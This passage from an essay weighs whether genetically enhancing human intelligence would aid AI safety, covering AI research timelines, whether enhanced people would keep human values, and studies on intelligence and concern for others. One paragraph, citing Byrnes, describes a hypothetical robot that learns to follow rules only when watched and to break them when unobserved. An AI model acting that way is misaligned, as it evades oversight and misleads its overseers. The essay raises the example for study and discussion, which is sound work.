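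The reversal test applies to any risk, so it does not depend on the premise. The observation that helping takes more knowledge than harming does not depend on it either. The concern about slow regulation would apply equally to engineered viruses. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent could still want enhanced alignment researchers. But they would have to weigh a halt lasting decades against the diseases that AI might cure in that time.

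### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, once proposed producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection while trying to delay AI. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai raised a serious doubt about this approach. About 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, make no attempt to address the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but that no longer explains their inaction. Wei Dai concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see what most needs doing, may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

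Another commenter pointed out that 11 million is too high, because test makers set the average using people in rich, healthy countries. Later estimates in the discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, but these lower figures do not affect the objection.

However, the small share of very intelligent people who work on AI safety does not show a weak correlation unless it is compared with the share among everyone else. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen implies that about 3,000 people work on AI safety. If even a tenth of them had IQs above 145, people above that level would be more than 80 times as likely to do this work as people below it. Many more very intelligent people work on making AI more capable, though, and that does weaken the case for enhancement.

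A commenter on Wei Dai's 2025 post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argued that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. The simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed up everything, so the world would end up in the same place sooner. The commenter also doubted that slightly smarter researchers would recognise the danger, because intelligence and good judgement about AI seem almost unrelated among people today. Enhanced people would not automatically be in charge, either, since millions of people are already more intelligent than some of those who run countries and AI companies.

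Benson-Tilsen called Wei Dai's point a good question and had not settled on an answer, but still expected enhancement to be very valuable. He also stressed influencing other traits, for example through good parenting, and raising enhanced children in a healthy intellectual culture.

Part of Benson-Tilsen's argument in the FAQ is that if enhancement became common, some people would by chance combine great intelligence with the wisdom and persistence that nobody knows how to select for. If one person in a thousand has those qualities, whatever their IQ, there would be two or three such people among today's 2,400 people above IQ 175, and a thousand among a million people above that IQ.

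Enhancement would increase the number of brilliant, reckless people by the same factor as the number of brilliant, careful ones. It would favour safety only if the extra careful people made a bigger difference than the extra reckless ones. This could happen if, for example, alignment research needs a thousand exceptional people and has only three, while AI development already has enough talent and mainly lacks computers. Nobody has shown that the two fields differ in this way.

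### Whether enhanced people would arrive in time

Enhanced researchers can influence general AI only if they exist before it does. If parents select an embryo now, in December 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and might start research between 2047 and 2049. Selection with present methods would add only about 7 IQ points. One participant in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's second essay thought that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. The first researchers enhanced this way would then start work in the 2050s.

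AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI model Claude writes much of the code. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration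 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models were compared with 24 human experts. A separate coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so the models gained nothing from being better programmers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

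These problems had quick, clear scores, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no wholly new ideas, but the experts' submissions contained none either.

The test also left out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic came closer to studying this with a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, in which the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 per cent of the time. If AI models are worse at this kind of judgement than at choosing experiments, they will help AI development more than alignment, which is the same imbalance that critics fear from enhanced people.

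Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 per cent. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Even mid-2030 is more than sixteen years before a child selected today could start research.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if general AI arrived within fifteen years, but thinks nobody should be confident that it will. On this view, today's models got most of their skills from human examples and are still much worse than people at learning from little data and forming good new concepts.

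Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement would be worth pursuing even if AI probably came first. Suppose general AI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, and would kill everyone. Suppose also that enhancement would end the danger for good, and that extra effort could bring this about in 40 years instead of 50. The reduction in the risk of extinction is then the chance that AI would have arrived in those ten years:

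reduction = (1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

The reduction is about 5 percentage points if *h* is 5 per cent, and about 1 point if *h* is 10 per cent. But a 69 per cent chance of superintelligence before 2030 corresponds to an *h* of about 30 per cent, which makes the reduction less than one in a million.

A constant *h* leaves out the possibility that present methods stall or that governments stop them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of this, and that *h* would then be 2 per cent a year. The reduction would be about 1.6 percentage points, however soon AI would otherwise arrive. Nearly all the value of genetic enhancement for AI safety therefore lies in cases where AI development stalls or stops, and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would deliberately create such a case.

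Enhancing adults might be no quicker. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent, so Benson-Tilsen expects developing a working method to take decades unless someone funds a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Whether neuroscience would produce AI first

Millidge gives another reason to expect machine intelligence before radically enhanced people. Monitoring such people's thoughts and correcting their motives would require a detailed understanding of the brain. Anyone with that understanding could program the brain's methods into a computer or emulate a whole brain, without waiting for enhanced people to grow up. Millidge concludes that there are surprisingly few scenarios in which enhanced people take off well before machine intelligence arrives.

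Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar worry about implants. To load experiences directly into a brain, scientists would have to work out how it stores them. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they suggest that AI researchers might use a partial understanding of this before the biologists had finished.

The argument is persuasive for implants that have to interpret thoughts, but much weaker for genetic selection. A polygenic score is built from correlations, so a geneticist can select thousands of variants without knowing what any of them does in the brain. Benson-Tilsen points out in the *FAQ* that the necessary data come from people who are already alive. The missing techniques, such as turning a skin cell into an egg, are in stem-cell biology and do not help anyone build machine intelligence.

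Genetic methods avoid the problem only until the useful variants run out. After that, people would have to invent better ways of learning, which might also work in a computer. The inventors, who might be enhanced themselves by then, could write an invention into a genome and wait twenty years, or program it and start testing within days. Unless something stopped them from choosing the computer, the direct route would turn into the indirect one.

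## Whether a human brain brings human values with it

Everyone else's future would depend partly on what enhanced people wanted, however fast they progressed. Supporters of enhancement mostly expect them to want what decent people want now, because they would still be human. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhanced people would have "essentially the same brain architecture, emotions, etc." as everyone else. They think even an AI that sounds friendly has motives very unlike a person's, but they see no reason to expect modestly smarter people to differ that much from ordinary ones.

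kh, in the essay that answers Millidge's, makes a more general version of the argument:

1. What someone values depends on the structure of their mind and on their upbringing, and a small change in either makes only a small change in their values.
2. An enhanced person who grew up in a society much like ours would differ only somewhat from people today.
3. People today have fairly good values, including concern for others.
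4. Therefore the enhanced person would have fairly good values too.

kh also applies the argument to humanity as a whole, and compares making a mind to shooting an arrow. When people describe good values, they are more or less drawing a target around the spot where their own arrow landed. Shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is a decent way to hit the target again. An attraction of this argument is that nobody has to know what values are, or how a brain produces them, in order to use it.

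### Whether small changes have small effects

One can write the claim about small changes as an inequality:

‖V(*s*′) − V(*s*)‖ ≤ *L* × ‖*s*′ − *s*‖

Here *s* describes a person's brain and upbringing, V(*s*) is their values, and the bars measure distance. *L* is how sensitive values are to everything else about the person. If *L* is small, slightly altered people will have values close to ours, but if it is large, a slight alteration can turn a kind person into a callous one even when the inequality holds. kh calls the dependence only "kinda-smooth", and nobody has measured *L*.

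Individuals' values sometimes seem to vary a lot. Roughly one adult in a hundred has very little concern for anyone else, and many of these people grew up in ordinary families with brothers and sisters who do care. People's values can also change a great deal after a conversation, a book or a move to another country, none of which changes the brain's structure much.

Population averages are probably steadier than individuals. If 1 per cent of people are callous now, the share in a slightly altered population might be 1.5 per cent, and the rest could restrain them as they do today. This would be good enough for millions of enhanced people living in many countries, but less reassuring for a small team with great power. At a rate of 1 per cent, a team of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one callous person, and a team of a hundred has a 63 per cent chance.

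Yudkowsky and Soares rely on more than the brain itself. They expect to avoid serious trouble if the people are already visibly altruistic, the enhancement is slow, and the team works in a well-designed institution with the right incentives. They also consider it reasonable to worry that such a team might seize power. The altruism condition makes sense for adult volunteers, but nobody can see whether an embryo is altruistic, and large gains seem most likely from enhancing embryos.

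People with similar values may also want very different things once they have enough power, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants only to minimise suffering will agree about nearly every choice in ordinary life. But if they could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with happiness and the second would empty it of anything that could suffer. Carlsmith grants that people share genes, bodies, a type of brain and ways of growing up, but points out that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to prevent such disagreements. The worry is about near-absolute power, and Carlsmith expects that even with that much power, a great many people would let everyone live and make the future pleasant. It matters much less for a scientist with an IQ of 175 who has to obey the law.

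### How large the change would be

In the earlier example, 10,000 equally common variants account for half the variance in IQ. Raising IQ by 50 points would take about 330 changed copies, whereas two strangers differ by about 7,500 copies at the same places in the genome. So in this respect the enhanced child would be far more like the child they would otherwise have been than like any unrelated person.

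Suppose each of those variants also affected concern for others, half raising it and half lowering it, with no connection to their effect on IQ. Most of the effects of 330 changes on concern would then cancel. The typical shift in concern, up or down, would be about a quarter of the SD that these variants produce among ordinary people. Even the 700 changes needed to raise IQ by 7 SD would typically shift concern by little more than a third of that SD.

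This is a good reason to think the change would be slight, but it has two weaknesses. First, the effects would not cancel if variants that raise intelligence tended to lower concern, which researchers can test by measurement. Second, the 330 changes all raise IQ, by more than three SD in total, so if concern depends on intelligence itself, the change would be large. For example, a person who finds everyone else's conversation as simple as a small child's might stop treating other adults as equals, regardless of which variants raised their intelligence.

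The changes may also build up over several rounds of enhancement. Suppose each round shifts people's values by an amount *d*. If the direction is random each time, ten rounds will typically shift them by about 3.2*d*, because some shifts undo others. If the direction is always the same, ten rounds shift them by 10*d*. Repeated selection for intelligence pushes the same way every time, so any side effect on values probably would too. The tenth generation might then have little in common with the first, even if no generation saw much difference between itself and its children.

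Upbringing would change as well. The first enhanced children would have ordinary parents, teachers and friends, but their grandchildren might hardly know anyone unenhanced. kh recommends enhancing people rather than building smarter AI for at least the next hundred years, or about four generations. The argument from similarity is strong for the first generation and gets weaker with each later one.

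### Whether present values are good enough to keep

kh's evidence that people have fairly good values is that most of them consider killing very wrong and would not do it in normal circumstances. Most also think stealing is wrong, and would be especially reluctant to take so much from someone that the person could no longer live decently.

"Normal circumstances" is an important qualification, since ordinary soldiers and officials have carried out genocides. People's treatment of animals is also discouraging. Most people dislike cruelty, yet humans slaughter tens of billions of land animals for food each year, often after miserable lives. If enhanced people had exactly our values but came to see the rest of us as we see animals, those values would not protect us. Unlike animals, however, unenhanced people could speak for themselves, and many would be the parents of enhanced people.

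So people with present values seem likely to be kind to each other when they regard each other as equals, but those values are much less dependable when one side is weaker and the other has something to gain.

### Millidge's case that good values come from culture

Millidge denies that a human brain brings good values with it. People have innate drives for self-preservation, pleasure, status and power, which often conflict with what is good for everyone. Clever people without a conscience plot betrayals and coups, and so do ordinary people in some situations. Nobody can reliably read their thoughts to find out in advance. Wealth and power also tend to corrupt people over time.

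On this view, the morality that people admire is mostly cultural. Societies cannot function without cooperation, so they teach unselfishness, often against what people would otherwise want. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge had proposed a theory of how this teaching works, while warning that it went well beyond established science and was almost certainly wrong in places. According to the theory, a child learns to predict what other people will say, including which actions they will call good or bad, and in doing so forms ideas such as honesty. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to these ideas, and the child begins to plan by asking what an honest person should do.

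In this theory, innate drives matter less when people are comfortable. Someone who is starving thinks about food, but someone with plenty of food and a safe home has few urges strong enough to determine what they do all day, so they follow the ideas they learned from their culture. Those ideas influence people less when following them requires great sacrifice or threatens basic needs.

If the theory is right, it weakens the case for enhancement less than Millidge suggests. Enhanced children who grew up among other people would hear the same stories, praise and blame as other children, and a brain that learns faster should pick up a culture at least as well. They would probably also be well off, and Millidge expects cultural ideas to have the most influence when people are well off. Millidge says that even language models, which have no human brain, have a strong grasp of present-day morality.

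A person can know what others consider right without caring about it. In *Computational anatomy of human values*, Millidge treats the step from having moral ideas to being motivated by them as the most uncertain part of making an AI good. If something innate makes most people take that step, then the human brain contributes more to human values than Millidge suggests.

### Innate drives that make people absorb a culture

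Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, thinks human values have a partly innate basis. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) traces compassion, friendship and the sense of fairness, along with spite, to innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old regions deep in the brain. If he is right, human nature includes kindness as well as selfishness.

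In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes describes a drive for approval. We feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and the feeling spreads to situations where we only imagine what they would think. People therefore follow rules when nobody is watching, and take pride in doing so. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot is seen following the rules. The robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, and would break them whenever it could do so unnoticed.

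Other researchers have proposed similar ideas. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is how norms begin to spread. *Value Internalization* (2024) presents a computer model in which a caregiver's feedback trains an internal source of reward that continues after the caregiver has gone. In simulations, this kept learners from losing the behaviour they had been taught. There is less evidence about real people. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) write in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that the large literature on human values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

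If Byrnes is right, a human brain supplies some sympathy and a strong tendency to adopt the values of people whose approval matters. The argument from shared architecture then supports the narrower conclusion that enhanced people would keep this tendency if the enhancement did not damage it, but that the values they adopted would depend on whom they admired. A child with ordinary parents and friends would want ordinary people's approval, but an adult whose friends and heroes were all enhanced might not. Byrnes also points out that the drive for approval does nothing in particular to keep values fixed. People will usually want to change their values if their friends would admire them for it.

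Nettle and Heintz explain in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective* that the contrast between nature and culture is too simple. People remember some parts of a story or moral rule better than others and pass on a slightly different version. After many retellings, it becomes one that human minds find easy to learn and accept. Their examples are languages that children can learn, tunes that people can sing and moral systems that people can live with.

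This helps to explain why societies with no contact share so much of their morality. It also means a slight change in people's minds could eventually have a large effect on their culture. If enhanced people found a traditional duty a little less convincing than we do, each generation might teach it a little less firmly, and it might disappear after several generations. Living among ordinary people would slow this down, because enhanced people would keep hearing the traditional view.

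### Whether changing values means losing them

Millidge's other argument is historical. Our values are very different from those of almost all past societies, and many of our ancestors would consider them a serious decline. Millidge sees no reason to expect the values of enhanced people, or of ordinary people in the future, to drift any less far from ours. Like an AI whose values had gone wrong, those people would not regard the change as a loss.

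kh replies that the way a change comes about matters. If a machine that wanted only to make a certain molecular pattern replaced our society, this would not show that we had valued the pattern all along. If people thought carefully, learned more, became better versions of themselves and then decided that the pattern was worth making, they might be right. kh expects enhancement to be mostly a change of this second kind, because people would make each decision themselves, with plenty of time to think.

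Millidge had anticipated this defence and called it unfalsifiable, since nobody can rerun history to see where better or worse reflection would have led. That seems too strong, because historians can often find out what persuaded people. Many opponents of slavery, for example, appealed to religious beliefs that slave owners shared, and former slaves told readers facts they had not known. An earlier person could have followed and accepted those reasons. A change that spread only because it made some people rich would not pass this test. Many real changes have both kinds of cause, so they are hard but not impossible to judge.

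kh's reply is only partly reassuring, because it shows that values can change without going wrong but not that enhanced people's values would change this way. Even honest reflection might lead them to conclusions that are bad for everyone else.

Enhanced people could lose some of our values, though, and still care about others. Past societies disagreed with us about religion, sex, honour and punishment, but their members still loved their children, mourned their friends and condemned murder within the group. Who belonged to the group varied much more. Slave owners, for example, were often devoted to their own families. History therefore suggests that enhanced people would still care about someone, but it is much less certain that they would care about the unenhanced.

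### Reasons to care and reasons to cooperate

kh lists many social reasons to expect a future with enhanced people to go well for everyone. Some are reasons to expect concern for others. Some would only give enhanced people an interest in keeping the peace, and a few concern neither. For example, kh imagines enhanced people founding their own state and making the rest of the world uninhabitable, which kills everyone outside. kh considers this very bad but still values it as a human future. Whatever one thinks of that, it is no comfort to the people outside.

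The table sorts the reasons that bear on how enhanced people would treat others. The last column covers the case where enhanced people no longer need anyone else's work, trade or goodwill.

| Reason | What it supports | If they needed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy comes more easily between similar minds | Concern | Lasts, but weakens as minds grow apart |
| Ties of family and friendship | Concern for particular people | Last for a generation or two, then thin out |
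| Most people think killing and theft are wrong | Concern and restraint | Lasts if they keep teaching it |
| Everyone needs the same air, water and food | Peaceful coexistence | Lasts in part |
| Ordinary people remain employable | Cooperation | Ends |
| Everyone lives under the same laws and institutions | Cooperation | Lasts only if they choose to keep them |
| Change is slow | Time to notice and respond | Lasts, but others have less power to respond |

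Shared needs prevent some harms better than others. People who breathe the same air have a selfish reason not to poison it, whereas a machine might not have one. But two groups that need the same farmland are rivals for it, and European settlers took land from people who had the same bodily needs as they did.

kh expects ordinary people to stay employable for a long time because enhanced people would be expensive to produce and would need as much food as anyone else. An AI company, by contrast, can copy its best worker cheaply. This is plausible for the first few decades. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes what could happen if the methods kept improving quickly. Each group of enhanced people would risk losing out to the next in the competition for jobs and other social goods, in what Sparrow calls an "enhanced rat race". Being useful would then be a temporary protection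 even for the enhanced.

The law could protect people for longer. kh gives the example of a rule against tricking the parents of a brilliant child out of their property. The same rule would naturally protect the Amish, who avoid much modern technology. Enhanced people would have reason to support it as long as they or their parents might need it. They would also come from many families and countries, so no single owner would control them all. Carlsmith similarly argues that people today live together peacefully partly because they share values, but also because nobody has enough power to impose their own on everyone else.

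People look after parents who can no longer do anything for them, so family ties are more than a reason to cooperate. kh adds that a short chain of people who care about each other connects almost any two people on Earth. Few people worry much about a friend of a friend of a friend, so the main effect of these chains is that nearly everyone would have somebody to speak up for them. This would work well while most enhanced people had unenhanced relatives, but badly once the two groups no longer shared friends and family.

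### If enhanced people needed nobody else

The enhanced would be left with sympathy, love for particular people, and whatever morality they had made their own. People already help others from whom they expect nothing, such as strangers with severe disabilities, which is some evidence of how strong these motives are. They are less generous to people far away. In 2024 the main donor countries spent about a third of 1 per cent of their national income on foreign aid, some of it for diplomatic advantage.

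Even this much generosity might keep people comfortable. If the economy of the enhanced were a thousand times as large as today's world economy, a third of 1 per cent of it would be more than three times what the world now produces. But this would not help people living on land the enhanced wanted, since a larger economy does not create more land.

How much sympathy people feel also depends partly on whether they need the other person. According to Byrnes in *Social drives 1* (2025), sympathy can fail when people aren't paying attention, don't see the other as a person, regard them as an enemy, or wrongly believe the other person is doing well. People also feel less for someone who seems unimportant to them. Enhanced people who had no use for the rest of us might therefore care less about us, even without being argued out of caring. They would also have a motive to look away from other people's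 suffering, because it is unpleasant to watch.

Enhanced people who still cared about us might not respect our wishes. Byrnes suggests that sympathy alone would push people to slip a happiness drug into an unhappy friend's drink, and that wanting approval usually stops them. Enhanced people who felt sorry for us but did not mind what we thought of them might do something similar and consider it kind.

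## What is known about intelligence and concern for others

Nobody has yet made a person much more intelligent and then observed how that person treated others. The closest evidence comes from studies in which psychologists and economists compare people who already differ in intelligence. On the whole, smarter people seem to be about as caring as everyone else. But most of this evidence is self-reported, and almost none of it concerns people as intelligent as supporters of strong amplification hope to produce.

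### Giving, cooperating and saying the right thing

It is hard to explain why someone would secretly give money to a stranger they will never meet unless they care at least a little about other people. A trader who treats a regular customer fairly may just want to keep the business. Someone who tells a psychologist that they feel sorry for the poor gives up nothing by saying so, and may say it because they know it sounds better.

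Research on intelligence covers all three kinds of behaviour. Secret giving is by far the best guide to how enhanced people would act once they no longer needed anyone, but researchers have studied it least, because studying it takes real money and careful arrangements, whereas they can send a questionnaire to thousands of people.

### What people say about themselves

Psychologists use the term "agreeableness" for the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative. They usually measure it by asking people how well various statements describe them. In *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues combined 272 studies of 162,636 people. In the 196 studies that measured agreeableness, its average correlation with intelligence was 0.00, with a margin of error below 0.02.

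Agreeableness is a broad trait, so an average correlation of zero could hide positive correlations for some of its parts and negative ones for others. The table therefore gives figures for narrower traits. The last column multiplies each correlation by three to give the expected difference for someone 3 SD more intelligent.

| Self-rated trait | Correlation with intelligence | People studied | Expected difference at +3 SD |
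|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion (Big Five Aspect Scales) | 0.10 | 3,044 | +0.30 SD |
| Compassion (Big Five Inventory–2) | 0.01 | 1,477 | +0.03 SD |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 28,635 | −0.21 SD |
| Tender-mindedness | −0.05 | 28,635 | −0.15 SD |
| Modesty | −0.08 | 28,635 | −0.24 SD |
| Trust | 0.04 | 28,635 | +0.12 SD |
| Honesty and humility | 0.02 | 32,165 | +0.06 SD |
| Lack of greed | 0.06 | 29,846 | +0.18 SD |

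Compassion and altruism mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but smarter people tend to score slightly higher on questions about one and slightly lower on questions about the other. The wording of the questions may matter as much as any real difference between people. The correlation between intelligence and agreeableness also varied between studies more than chance would explain, and in a particular population it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.16. Many participants were students or job applicants, who vary less in intelligence than the general public, which tends to weaken correlations.

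Individual studies have found stronger links in both directions. Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better decisions, found a correlation of 0.12 between IQ and self-reported empathy. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, a 2024 study, found that smarter people were less agreeable, with a correlation of −0.24, but its measure of agreeableness also reflected how hostile and suspicious people felt. An average from 196 studies is much stronger evidence than either result.

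### One very large study

Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general intelligence, after correcting for unreliable tests, in 17 samples totalling 357,568 people. But 99 per cent of those people came from one study, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. An appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, gives a correlation of −0.01 for the other 16 samples, which contain 3,021 people.

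Project Talent deserves some weight because its sample was representative, unlike most of the others, but its results call for caution. Adding it to the main tables in *Intelligence-Personality Relations* raises the correlation of intelligence with industriousness from 0.13 to 0.32, with even temper from 0.08 to 0.29, and with orderliness from −0.03 to 0.17. So the brighter teenagers described themselves more favorably on many traits besides compassion. They may really have been kinder, calmer, tidier and harder-working, but they may also have been quicker to see which answers looked good. If so, much of the 0.26 correlation with compassion would come from giving approved answers.

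The studies behind the book are also fairly old. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, which holds the data, covers research from 1925 to 2013.

Stanek and Ones expected people with higher cognitive ability to be compassionate but less polite. They consider that such people may be less polite because they don't need politeness as much to get what they want. If that were true, people who needed others even less might treat them worse. The evidence is weak, though. Politeness correlates at −0.12 with the ability to work out a rule from examples, but at 0.00 with general intelligence.

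### What a correlation of 0.1 predicts

When both traits are measured in SDs, the prediction is simple:

expected difference in concern = *r* × difference in intelligence

If the correlation (*r*) between intelligence and concern for others is 0.1, someone 3 SD above average in intelligence (IQ 145) should be 0.3 SD above average in concern. The spread around that prediction is √(1 − *r*²), or 0.995 SD, almost as wide as the 1 SD in the whole population. Intelligence is therefore a very weak predictor of how much someone cares. Of people with an IQ of 145, about 62 per cent would be more caring than the average person and 38 per cent less caring.

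A small shift in average concern can have a large effect on the share of people who hardly care about anyone. Suppose concern follows a normal curve and these people are the bottom 1 per cent. If the correlation between intelligence and concern (*r*) is 0.1, only about one person in 240 at IQ 145 would fall that low. If *r* is −0.1, about one in 48 would. A team of ten people at IQ 145 would have a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such person in the first case and a 19 per cent chance in the second, compared with 10 per cent for ten people chosen at random. The research on agreeableness does not clearly rule out either correlation, so it does not show whether the IQ 145 team would be safer than the random one.

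### Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism

Researchers have also studied three traits that involve a lack of concern for others, which psychologists call the dark triad. Psychopathy combines manipulativeness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse with impulsive, often criminal behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to use other people, and narcissism is a sense of being superior to them.

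*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found a correlation of −0.08 between psychopathy and intelligence among 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism (only 1,901 people) and narcissism (only 2,634) were both about 0.02, and neither differs reliably from zero. These results are some evidence against the idea that clever people tend to be ruthless.

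Most of the psychopathy studies use a checklist that a trained interviewer completes, usually with access to the person's records, so people cannot get a good score just by claiming to be kind, as they could on a personality questionnaire. But researchers mostly use this checklist in prisons and secure hospitals, so callous people clever enough to stay out of prison would probably be missing from the data. Their absence would make psychopathy look more strongly associated with low intelligence than it is.

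The negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence also comes mainly from impulsive and criminal behaviour. Superficial charm and manipulation are unrelated to intelligence. Smarter people may therefore commit fewer crimes because they think ahead or have better ways of earning a living, rather than because they care more about the victims. Lack of empathy and remorse, the most relevant part of psychopathy, seems to have a correlation of about −0.16 with intelligence. That would be mildly good news, but the figure comes from a dozen studies at most.

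The meta-analysis also combined the original records of 966 people from seven studies and found a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence. Within most of the seven studies, the correlation was about −0.1. Differences between institutions may explain part of the gap, since an institution whose inmates scored high on psychopathy and low on intelligence would strengthen the pooled correlation. The figure from the full set of studies seems more trustworthy.

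Machiavellianism might be an exception to the generally reassuring pattern. In Stanek and Ones's tables, it is unrelated to general intelligence but correlates at 0.13 with the ability to work out a rule from examples, though that figure is based on only four samples. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* reports that Kowalski and colleagues found a similar link and explained it by the tactical and analytical skills that go with the trait. Intelligence could make people who want to exploit others better at doing so, even if it has no effect on how many such people there are.

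### Giving to strangers

The Global Preference Survey measured generosity and trust, among other things, in 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure generosity, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, asked people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, and how willing they were, from 0 to 10, to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. To measure trust, they asked people to rate how strongly they assumed that others had only the best intentions.

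On average, people with higher cognitive ability described themselves as more altruistic and more trusting, although the relationships differed between countries. But the survey's measure of cognitive ability was also a self-rating, from 0 to 10, of the statement "I am good at math". Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, and some think well of themselves in general. Either tendency would create a positive correlation even if intelligence were unrelated to altruism or trust. Nobody had to give up the 1,000 euros, either, so the survey measures what people say about giving. Country of residence accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in altruism, whereas a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 per cent.

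The simplest test with real money is the dictator game. One player receives cash and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous partner who can do nothing in return. Whether more intelligent players give more is the most relevant question for enhancement, but the evidence on it is the least reliable, because the experiments have mostly used small groups of students and their results conflict.

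In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009), Burks and colleagues studied something close to costly giving among trainee lorry drivers. In their game, one player decided whether to cooperate, and the other then decided how to respond. The pair did not play again, so the second player had nothing to gain by returning a favour. Drivers with better cognitive skills predicted other people's choices more accurately. As second players, they also distinguished more sharply between partners who had cooperated and those who had not.

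This behaviour is closer to fairness than to unconditional kindness. It would protect people who could make the first generous move more than people with nothing to offer.

### Cooperating when it pays

The clearest experimental result is about cooperation between people who interact repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people by intelligence test score into higher and lower groups that were otherwise very similar. Members of each group then played games with one another over many rounds. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games where taking advantage of a partner brings an immediate gain and a later loss.

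The best-known game of this kind is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you and a partner earn £3 each if you both cooperate and £1 each if you both cheat. If only one of you cheats, the cheat earns £5 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that your partner cooperates until you cheat, then never cooperates again. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × £3, or £12. If you always cheat, you can expect £5 in the first round and £1 in each of the other three, or £8.

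A player who did not care about their partner should therefore cooperate. If both knew there would be only one round, the same player should cheat to get £5 rather than £3. The experiment shows that more intelligent people are better at finding a profitable way of working together and keeping to it. Proto and colleagues also sorted people by agreeableness, which should matter if kindness were the main cause of cooperation, but its effect soon faded.

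This is good news about how enhanced people would treat each other and anyone else whose cooperation they still wanted, but it is little evidence of how they would treat people they could cheat without hurting themselves.

A later experiment is less encouraging about relations between people of unequal intelligence. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players information about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In another game, both players wanted to agree on an outcome but each preferred a different one. When the difference in payoffs was small, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, and the pairs coordinated less well.

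Enhanced people would usually know when they were dealing with someone unenhanced, so this situation is closer to theirs than one in which partners are equals. The gap in ability would also be far larger than any between players in a laboratory. But the experiment tested strangers in an artificial game, whereas enhanced people who grew up with unenhanced parents and friends would have had years to learn whom they could trust.

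### Exceptionally able people

Studies of gifted people come a little closer to the levels of intelligence that matter here. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* compares the general population with members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on intelligence tests. It also reviews earlier research, which found consistent links between giftedness and only two of the five broad personality traits. Gifted people were about half an SD more open to new ideas and experiences, and in one study gifted students were about a quarter of an SD less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions. Agreeableness had no consistent link with giftedness.

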